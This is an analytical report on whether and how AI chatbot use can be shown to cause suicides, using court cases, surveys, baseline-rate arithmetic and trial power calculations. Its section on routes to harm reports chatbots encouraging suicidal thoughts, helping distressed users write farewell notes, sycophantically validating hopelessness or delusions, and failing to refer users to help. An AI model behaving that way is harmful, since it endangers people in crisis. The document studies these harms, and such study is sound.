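# Detecting and attributing suicides and other rare severe outcomes linked to AI chatbot use

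## What would it mean for a chatbot to have caused a suicide?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. They include general assistants, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and services like Character.AI that let people talk with invented characters. Hundreds of millions of people use them, many to talk through private troubles, and since 2023 families, doctors and prosecutors have linked some suicides to those conversations. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, counted 11 publicly reported deaths by December 2025. She deliberately described them as "linked to" chatbots rather than "caused by" them.

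Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. According to his mother's complaint, he started using Character.AI in April 2023, withdrew from the people around him, fell in love with one of its characters, and was messaging that character moments before he died (summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, told a US Senate subcommittee that his death was avoidable (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Would he have died without the chatbot?

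### Cause as a difference

Epidemiologists, along with many philosophers and lawyers, define a cause as something that makes a difference to what happens. Under this counterfactual definition, the chatbot caused Setzer's death if he would have lived without it, with everything else the same. Garcia makes this claim when she uses the word "avoidable".

"Absent" could mean that Setzer never installs the app, that he installs it but the characters drop their roles the first time he mentions suicide and tell him to talk to a person, or that only the final exchange goes differently. Never installing the app might have saved him even if a different final exchange would not have, because by then he had spent months pulling away from family and friends. A causal claim therefore needs to state both the exposure (which product, which version of the model, how much use and of what kind) and the alternative.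 Two people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about cause if one compares the chatbot with a safer chatbot and the other compares it with no chatbot.

Nobody can observe the life Setzer would have led without the app. The complaint relies partly on timing, since his decline began after he started using it. But his therapist, who did not know about the app, attributed his problems to social media. He was also close to the age at which mental disorders most often begin, which is 14.5 according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026). A decline at 14 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of what caused it.

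General causation means that chatbot use can cause suicide in some people, and specific causation means that it caused a particular person's death. If a chatbot caused Setzer's death, then chatbots can cause suicide. But chatbots could cause some deaths every year and still have played no part in a particular death that followed a long conversation with one. Comparisons between large groups are mainly evidence about general causation, while the details of one person's life are mainly evidence about specific causation.

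A death can also have more than one cause. A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, and removing any one of them prevents it. If Setzer would have lived without the chatbot, and would also have lived without his anxiety and mood disorder, then each was a cause of his death. Their contributions need not add up to 100%, so evidence that he was already ill does not reduce the chatbot's contribution, and his illness may be what made him vulnerable to the chatbot.

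Everyone dies eventually, so causing a death always means bringing it forward. A chatbot might hasten by a week a suicide that was going to happen anyway, or it might lead someone to act on suicidal thoughts during a crisis that would have passed, when they might otherwise have lived another fifty years. The two cases can look identical during the crisis. A study that counts deaths over a whole year will pick up the second as an extra death but will mostly miss the first, because that person would usually have died within the same year anyway.

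### The argument from complexity

*Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, an essay on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that saying a chatbot caused a suicide always claims too much, because even experts are bad at predicting suicide. Igor Galynker, a New York psychiatrist, lost three patients to suicide in almost 40 years of practice, and none of them had told him they intended to harm themselves. According to one literature review, about half of the people who die by suicide had denied any such intention in the preceding week or month. The essay also describes Marisa Russello, who went to the cinema one evening with no thought of suicide and attempted it later that night. The essay concludes that if psychiatrists who know their patients cannot foresee a suicide, nobody can say that a chatbot caused one. Such a claim would assume that the person's hopelessness would have lifted without the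 chatbot, and the essay finds no evidence for that.

The argument counts against explaining a suicide by a single cause. A headline such as "Chatbot kills teenager" leaves out illness, family, school, and the state of mental health care, and it encourages readers to believe that removing the chatbot would have solved the problem.

The argument is much less effective against the weaker claim that a chatbot was one cause among several. Smoking causes lung cancer even though doctors cannot predict which smokers will get it. And if we know too little about why people die by suicide to say that a chatbot made the difference, we also cannot rule it out. Russello's story arguably supports the opposite of the essay's conclusion. Someone interrupted her attempt, and she was alive to describe it nine years later. If a suicidal crisis can arrive and pass within hours, what a person hears during those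 hours could matter a great deal. Techdirt grants that some conversations could make a crisis worse. If a conversation makes a crisis so much worse that someone dies who would otherwise have survived, it has caused that death in the ordinary sense of the word.

The only part of the argument that holds up is the need for evidence. A plausible story about one person, however painful, cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

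### Routes from a conversation to a death

Researchers and families have proposed five main routes by which a chatbot might contribute.

The most direct way a chatbot could cause a suicide is by encouraging it. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 13.0% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. This figure relies on the teenagers' own interpretation of conversations that nobody else checked. Findings about chatbots from 2023 may also not apply to those from 2026. Axios reported in *Study* (2026) that Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal or psychotic crises and found recent models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly.

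A chatbot can also give practical information, or help with a task such as writing a farewell note. Transluce found that most models still help too readily with such tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Whether the information makes a difference depends on what the person would have found without the chatbot, for instance through a search engine.

Validation, in which the chatbot agrees that things are hopeless or joins in a delusion, works more slowly. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 74% had experienced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and it correlated with bad outcomes more strongly than any other behaviour in the survey (r = 0.39, a moderate correlation). Validation can do damage even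 if no single message is dangerous. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, describes users who drift into crisis over days or weeks, and lists harms such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people that can build up while nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe.

The chatbot may also take the place of human help. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, or she might have told no one. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, even indirectly, that they were thinking of it, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is telling no one. But 62% of the people whom Varadarajan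 and colleagues surveyed turned to AI partly to avoid burdening or worrying another person, while only 40% said they had no one they trusted, so some of them turned to AI even though they had someone they could tell.

The fifth route is failure to refer, in which the user reveals the danger and the chatbot does not direct them to a crisis line or a person. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at directing users to help.

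To test whether an act such as encouragement, information or validation caused a death, we imagine the conversation without the chatbot's words. Failing to refer the user to help is an omission, so testing it means imagining words the chatbot never produced, which requires a view of what it should have said. Garcia alleges both an act and an omission. She says that a chatbot character urged her son to "come home" to it, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide.

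The choice of comparison matters most for omissions. Compared with having no chatbot, a chatbot's failure to refer a user to a crisis line leaves the user no worse off, unless the chatbot has displaced someone who would have acted. Compared with a chatbot that responds well, the same failure can result in a death, but only if the referral would have prevented it. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional, though a sample of that size could miss a modest one. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. If that association is causal, failing to suggest talking to someone the user trusts may matter more than failing to give a hotline number, which is the omission critics usually complain about.

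Suicides that follow chatbot use can be compared with suicides that follow contact with human helpers. Roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the week before, according to a study that Speaking of Suicide cites, but people don't conclude from this that therapy killed them. Freedenthal distinguishes between acts and omissions. She expects a chatbot never to goad or instruct a suicidal person, but does not expect it to prevent the death of everyone who talks to it.

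### Lives saved, and the net effect

Some people say that a chatbot kept them alive. The best-known figures come from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika, a companion app, for more than a month. The survey took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Thirty of the students (3%) said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, which the paper's summary describes more loosely as halting their suicidal thoughts. They said this without being asked, so prompting is an unlikely explanation, and others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

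But the figure is a weak measure of lives saved. The study had no comparison group, and it could not include people who had disliked the app and left within a month, or anyone who had died. A person who says "it stopped me" is making a counterfactual claim, as Garcia is, and neither can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Replika in 2021 was also unusual in that it combined generated text with dialogues that clinical psychologists had scripted, and referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* interprets the result as a sign that chatbots may help mainly indirectly, such as by easing loneliness.

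Newer studies find that many users are satisfied with chatbots, but they provide little more evidence about whether chatbots prevent deaths. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Forty-two were satisfied, but the participants had volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and only four described themselves as actively suicidal at the time. Of the 202 people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 75% found their conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. Respondents who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as the rest, but more harm on nearly every measure. The goal on which AI fell furthest short of what people wanted was staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. There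 is also experimental evidence, but it concerns symptoms rather than deaths. In a trial that Cheng (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, a generative chatbot reduced depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms more than a place on a waiting list did. It seems likely that some people are alive because of a chatbot, but no one knows how many.

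Deaths caused and deaths prevented can cancel out in the statistics. Suppose that in a hypothetical population of chatbot users, 1,000 people would die by suicide in a year if chatbots did not exist. If chatbots cause 100 further deaths and prevent 100 of the original ones, the total is still 1,000 and the suicide rate is unchanged. The net effect, deaths caused minus deaths prevented, is zero, even though 100 people died because of chatbots who would otherwise have survived the year.

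So a flat suicide rate would not show that chatbots caused no deaths, and a proven death would not show that banning them saves lives. A legislator weighing a ban needs to know the net effect. A bereaved parent is asking whether a chatbot caused one death, and lives saved elsewhere are irrelevant to that question. An engineer has reason to consider deaths and rescues separately, since a safer product might prevent the 100 deaths and keep the 100 rescues. Comparing the 30 rescues reported by Replika users with the 11 deaths in Freedenthal's count would not give the net effect either. The rescues come from survivors who answered a survey, the deaths come from news reports and lawsuits, and neither count establishes what would have happened without the chatbot.

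### Why a higher death rate among users would not settle it

The natural way to look beyond individual cases is to compare groups. Relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 15 in 100,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year, and 10 in 100,000 non-users do, the relative risk is 1.5. A relative risk of 1 means the groups have the same risk, and one below 1 means users have a lower suicide risk than non-users.

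A relative risk above 1 can arise even if the chatbot harms no one. One reason is confounding, in which a third factor influences both chatbot use and suicide. Depression is the obvious candidate. In the invented figures below, chatbots have no effect on suicide, but depressed people are three times as common among users as among non-users.

| | Users | Deaths among users | Non-users | Deaths among non-users | Relative risk |
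|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With depression | 300,000 | 300 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Without depression | 700,000 | 70 | 900,000 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 370 | 1,000,000 | 190 | 1.9 |

Within each row of similar people, users and non-users die at the same rate. When the rows are combined, users seem to have almost twice the risk. Confounding can also hide a harm. Nagata and colleagues describe a study in which young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning were less so. A study that grouped them all as "users" could make chatbots look harmless, or even protective, because so many healthy people use them for homework.

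The other reason is reverse causation, where the outcome or its early signs lead to the exposure. People may seek out a chatbot because they are already becoming suicidal. A study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, reviewed by Nagata and colleagues, provides some evidence for this order of events. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later declines in mental health. This is a single study, and it measured dependence and symptoms, not deaths.

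The same ambiguity affects some of the most worrying figures in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the respondent from talking to other people, or reinforced a groundless belief. Among people with no active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with such thoughts and 90% of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients. Bad responses may have made people worse, or people in a worse state may raise more dangerous subjects and so draw more bad responses. Heavier users did not report more of this behaviour than lighter ones, which counts against the simple explanation that more chatbot use means more harm, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether the bad responses or the worse mental state came first. Nagata and colleagues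 conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of that evidence comes from surveys of this kind, which could hardly have demonstrated causation even if it existed, so their conclusion offers little reassurance.

Suppose a study overcame both problems and found a true relative risk of 1.5, with 150 deaths among users where 100 would have occurred anyway. That would establish general causation, but it would not identify which of the 150 people would otherwise have lived. The 50 additional deaths would also be a net figure, so if chatbots had prevented 20 deaths, they must have caused 70.

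The usual way to deal with confounding is to compare users and non-users who are equally depressed. That works if researchers measure depression before the chatbot use begins. If they measure it later, and months of conversation have deepened the depression, then matching people on depression removes part of the harm the researchers are trying to measure.

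## How many users would die by suicide if chatbots had no effect?

So many people use chatbots that some of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The expected number of deaths is roughly the number of users multiplied by the background rate, which is the suicide rate in a comparable population that doesn't use chatbots. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year.

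900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year, or about 1,560 a week

### Checking the inputs

The number of users is already out of date. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, which raises the expected number to 108,000 deaths a year. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted accounts, plus browser cookies for visitors who had not logged in. Someone with a work account and a private one would count twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. On the other hand, the figure leaves out people who use only other chatbots. ChatGPT draws about 71% of generative AI web traffic, according to PolitiFact.

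Weekly use is also a crude measure of exposure, because someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT every night.

The rate of 9 per 100,000 comes from the World Health Organization, whose latest estimates are for 2021. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts the number of suicides that year at 727,000, or about 9.2 per 100,000 people. News reports usually quote the age-standardised rate of 8.9, which WHO calculates for a fixed mix of ages so that countries and years can be compared. Only 86 of the 183 countries in the estimates register deaths well enough for WHO to use their records directly. WHO models the numbers for the other countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, and it thinks under-reporting is likely to be worse for suicide than for most other causes of death. A separate research group estimated 746,000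 deaths for the same year, according to HealthDay's *1990 to 2021 Saw Global Decline in Mortality Rate for Suicide*. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so it cannot have affected the rate.

The world rate needs adjusting because users are not a random sample of humanity, but adjusting for where they live probably changes it little. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) lists rates of 11.1 per 100,000 in Europe, 11.0 in North America, 9.6 in Africa, 8.6 in Asia and 6.6 in South America. In an invented mix with half of users in Asia, 15% each in Europe and North America, and 10% each in Africa and South America, the average rate would be 9.2, almost the same as the world rate.

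Age matters more. The world rate includes small children, who neither use ChatGPT nor die by suicide. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and leaving them out raises the rate to roughly 12. But Our World in Data also reports that suicide rates rise with age and are highest among people aged 70 and over, who probably use chatbots less than the young do, which would lower the figure. A proper adjustment would multiply the number of users of each age and sex in each country by that group's rate, then add the results.

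| Assumption | Users | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 user count | 900 million | 9 | 81,000 | 1,560 |
| September 2026 user count | 1.2 billion | 9 | 108,000 | 2,080 |
| Same, if a fifth are duplicates | 960 million | 9 | 86,400 | 1,660 |
| Same as second row, at South America's rate | 1.2 billion | 6.6 | 79,200 | 1,520 |
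| Same as second row, at the rate for people over 15 | 1.2 billion | 12 | 144,000 | 2,770 |

None of these rows accounts for the hardest problem, which is that users may differ from other people in their mental health. If chatbots attract people whose risk was already 20% above average, the second row should be about 130,000 deaths instead of 108,000. If someone then counted 120,000 actual deaths among users, chatbots would seem to have caused a net 12,000 deaths relative to the lower baseline, but to have prevented a net total of nearly 10,000 relative to the higher one. Nobody has made such a count, since death certificates do not record chatbot use.

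The calculation shows that the expected number is at least in the tens of thousands, but it is far too rough to use as a baseline for subtraction.

### Sam Altman's 1,500 a week

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. A few weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated on *The Tucker Carlson Show* that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. He added the caveat "assuming this is right" (The Singju Post, 2025).

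The estimate is roughly right. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. WHO's total for 2021 works out at 14,000 suicides a week, and a tenth of that is 1,400.

Fortune (2025) reported the figure as 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to ChatGPT before they died. Altman took a tenth of all suicides because a tenth of all people used ChatGPT, without looking at any actual deaths. This assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. People born between 1 January and 6 February are also about a tenth of the world's population, and some 1,400 of them die by suicide each week. Altman's estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT had caused thousands of suicides, prevented thousands, or had no effect.

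Altman also guessed that these users "probably talked about it" with ChatGPT. That could be true of many of them, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. He added that the company probably hadn't saved their lives, which is true by definition because the 1,500 are all people who died.

### How many users talk about suicide?

The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, for instance through delusions) or mania (a state of extreme energy and excitement). The two groups may overlap.

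At the world rate, 800 million people would have about 1,400 suicides a week, so the company flags more than 850 users for every expected death. WHO says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult death by suicide, which suggests roughly 28,000 attempts a week among these users, still a small fraction of the 1.2 million flagged each week. Either most people who write to ChatGPT about wanting to die are not about to attempt suicide, or the system misinterprets many of the people it flags.

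Nobody could read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so the estimates depend on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. OpenAI writes detailed guides to what counts as a sign of danger, and the classifier flags conversations that seem to fit them. It can miss a person who is in danger, perhaps because they speak indirectly, and it can wrongly flag someone who isn't, such as a novelist working on a scene or a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. Setting the classifier to miss fewer real cases makes it flag more false ones.

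When a category is rare, false positives can easily outnumber true positives. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table below applies the idea to 800 million users, with invented error rates.

| | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show suicidal planning or intent | 480,000 (0.06%) | 2,240,000 (0.28%) |
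| Share of them the classifier flags | 90% | 50% |
| Share of all other users it wrongly flags | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Correctly flagged | 432,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,232,000 (0.15%) | 1,200,000 (0.15%) |

In the first column, the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of the people who are not at risk, yet about two-thirds of the people it flags are false alarms. In the second, it misses half of the people who are at risk. Both columns produce OpenAI's 0.15%, but the true number of people at risk is nearly five times as high in the second.

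The psychosis figure is even more sensitive to false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be errors. OpenAI did not publish error rates for either category, or say whether it had corrected its estimates for them. It warned that the numbers "may change materially" as its methods improve. Human review would not fully remove the uncertainty either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in such conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Judging whether a stranger is suicidal is a different task, but it is probably not much easier.

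OpenAI does not seem to have updated the percentages since. With 1.2 billion users, they would mean that 1.8 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, assuming that neither the users nor the classifier has changed. In 2026 OpenAI described new systems that help ChatGPT recognise harmful intent across several conversations as well as within one. If the company used such a system to measure prevalence, its figure could rise even if no more users were suicidal.

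### What a count of cases can show

Suppose again that chatbots have no effect and that 108,000 users die by suicide in a year. How many of them would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before?

If people about to die by suicide were no more likely than anyone else to bring it up, 0.15% of them, or about 160 a year, would have had a flagged conversation in the week before they died. That estimate is certainly too low. A realistic figure is much higher, because people close to suicide have far more reason to talk about it. Some who would tell no one else may tell a chatbot, which is available at night and cannot be burdened or frightened. If one in ten told ChatGPT, 10,800 people a year, or about 200 a week, would have had such a conversation in the week before they died.

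Each of those deaths would leave behind a transcript in which the person wrote about suicide, and some of the transcripts would contain bad replies from the chatbot. A family reading one might feel sure that the chatbot contributed to the death. But in this hypothetical, chatbots have no effect, so all of these people would have died anyway. So even a large count of people who talked to a chatbot about suicide and then died cannot show that chatbots cause suicide.

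The publicly known deaths number a few dozen at most, against more than a billion users, but this doesn't show that any effect must be tiny, as defenders of chatbots sometimes infer. A death's link to a chatbot becomes known only if someone gets into the person's account, reads the conversations, thinks they matter, and tells a lawyer or a journalist. Most people's chats stay unread. If nobody had read Sophie Rottenberg's, her death would have looked like one with no connection to AI. Reports that reach doctors or regulators have similar gaps.

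The number of publicly known cases reveals little about how many deaths chatbots cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10,800 users who discuss suicide with ChatGPT would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect, and that 20 of those deaths, or one in 540, become public. If ChatGPT caused another 1,000 deaths a year and those became public at the same rate, the number of known cases would rise from 20 to about 22, and nobody would notice the difference. Deaths that a chatbot caused might well become public more often than the rest, since their transcripts would probably be more shocking, but no one knows how much more often. Until researchers review the records of a representative sample of people who have died, the number of known cases will mostly reflect how often people look for them.

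### Asking people about people they know

When nobody has read the chat logs, researchers can survey the public instead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried this for psychosis linked to chatbots in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. A survey that asks people only about themselves needs a very large sample to find a rare condition, and people are unlikely to fill it in during a psychotic episode. Alexander therefore asked his readers whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of chatbot-linked psychosis. He did not reveal the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part.

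Alexander got 4,156 responses, and 1.7% said yes. He assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in their circle, or 623,400 people in total. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked how many people in the same circles had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% had an identical twin, compared with a true figure of 0.4%, and that 1.2% were called Michael, compared with 1.3% in the United States.

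Alexander then sorted the 66 cases that respondents had described clearly enough. Six did not sound like psychosis. Of the other 60 people, 19 had a psychotic illness before they used AI, and another 19 had a known risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but otherwise functioned normally. The remaining six had no known history and now seemed truly psychotic. Counting only those six, he estimated a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

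Both numbers are less reliable than the check suggests. The 150 is a guess, and if the true figure were 75, the rate would double. Friends know a person's name, but they may not know about a breakdown that the family has kept quiet. They may also stretch "close" to include someone they barely know who has a memorable story, but they would have no reason to do that for someone named Michael. Alexander accepts that the survey misses cases friends didn't notice and that his readers are richer, more educated and more enthusiastic about AI than most people. He offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The strict estimate depends on six people, so chance alone could easily have made it two or three times too high or too low.

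The definition matters at least as much. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% of respondents reported seeing AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. That is eight times Alexander's 1.7%, even though it covers a much smaller circle of people. OpenAI's 0.07% is seven times Alexander's looser rate, even though OpenAI counts a single week and he counts a year. But OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, while Alexander's respondents reported cases that they linked to AI.

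That link is the weakest part of the survey's evidence for causation. Some chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, and their delusions might feature a chatbot simply because they talk to one every day. The strict estimate does not exclude them. It may also leave out people whom a chatbot did harm, since someone with bipolar disorder who had been stable for years could be especially vulnerable to a chatbot triggering an episode.

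The method would work less well for suicide. A circle of 623,400 people would have about 56 suicides a year at the world rate, and friends would know about most of them. But if about 15% of the circle used ChatGPT weekly, as in the world as a whole, only about eight of the dead would have been users. Respondents would rarely know what was in those users' chatbot conversations.

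## Why can randomised trials not detect an effect on suicide?

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to get the chatbot or not. The two groups then have roughly equal numbers of depressed people, and of people with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. This prevents both confounding and reverse causation, so if one group later has more suicides than chance can explain, the chatbot caused the difference.

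Suicide is so rare that a trial of a thousand people will usually end with no suicides in either group, whether or not chatbots affect the risk.

### How many people would a trial need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Under those two conventions, the number of people needed in each group, or "arm", is roughly

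n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. *Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, uses a slightly longer formula that gives almost the same results when risks are this small.

Suppose that without chatbots, 10 in 100,000 people a year die by suicide, which is close to the world rate, and that chatbots double the risk. Then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.0002, and the part in square brackets is about 0.0003.

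n = 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The trial would need about 470,000 people in total, followed for a year. Smaller effects need many more.

| If chatbots raise the risk by | People needed per arm for one year | Expected suicides without chatbot | Expected suicides with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (it doubles) | 235,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 50% | 785,000 | 79 | 118 |
| 10% | 16.5 million | 1,650 | 1,815 |

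The number of participants needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in risk. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 70 times as many people. Yet a 10% rise in suicides among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would mean another 10,800 deaths a year, on top of the 108,000 already expected.

These figures also assume that everyone follows their assignment for a year, which is unlikely among people asked to give up chatbots. Suppose 30% of the chatbot-free arm use chatbots anyway, and 30% of the other arm never use them. If chatbots double the risk, the arms would then have 13 and 17 suicides per 100,000 instead of 10 and 20, and the trial would need almost 1.5 million people per arm.

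O'Connor and Portzky (2018) conclude in *Looking to the Future* that almost all clinical trials have been too small to detect a change in suicide rates. When they asked contributors to a handbook on suicide prevention to name the field's main challenges, the rarity of suicide and the small size of trials came up most often. Even a trial that counts suicide attempts as well as suicides would need to be very large. *The PRINTEMPS study*, the 2020 protocol for a French trial of a prevention app and website, reports that a trial randomising individuals would need 1,229,350 participants to detect an 11.6% fall in this combined outcome, which is much more common than suicide alone and affects about 0.2% of people a year.

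One way to get enough deaths is to study a whole region. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* reports that the study needed at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20% fall. The researchers chose the province of Noord-Brabant, which had 365 suicides in 2017, and took the deaths from official statistics, so they did not have to follow individual people. This design works for a new prevention programme, which can start in one place before another, but it is much harder to use for chatbots, because anyone with a phone can already use them.

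### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

In one of the larger trials of a general chatbot, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 counted as having completed the study.

Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three types of conversation, making nine groups. Some could choose any subject, some got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic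 use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages of voice faded among people who used it more. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

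The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues did not assign how much time people spent with it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, though someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier. Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparisons between versions. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, so the adjustment leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking.

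All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without it. Loneliness fell a little overall, but Fang and colleagues note that the holidays or the season could explain that. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did have a chatbot-free group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

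How many suicides should Fang and colleagues have expected?

981 × 10 ÷ 100,000 × 28 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0075

Researchers would have to run the trial about 130 times to expect one suicide. If ChatGPT doubled the risk, the expected number in a single trial would be 0.015, so the trial would almost certainly still have recorded none.

The participants also had little in common with the people in the lawsuits. They used the chatbot for an average of about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Their mean age was 40. Sewell Setzer was 14 and, according to his mother's complaint, had used Character.AI for ten months.

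### What can no deaths rule out?

A trial with no deaths still provides some information about the risk. Under the rule of three, if none of n people has the outcome, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3 ÷ n.

The rule follows from the chance that no cases occur among n people. If each person's risk is p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any risk higher than 3 ÷ n would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

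For 981 people the limit is 3 ÷ 981, or about 0.3% in four weeks. The background rate over four weeks is about 0.0008%, so the trial could rule out only a risk about 400 times the background rate or higher. If a chatbot multiplied the risk of suicide by 100, there would still have been almost an even chance of no deaths in the trial.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a 2024 review of drug safety methods. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide from 2007, warns against calling a drug safe just because its trials recorded no serious harm. It recommends asking how many people the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

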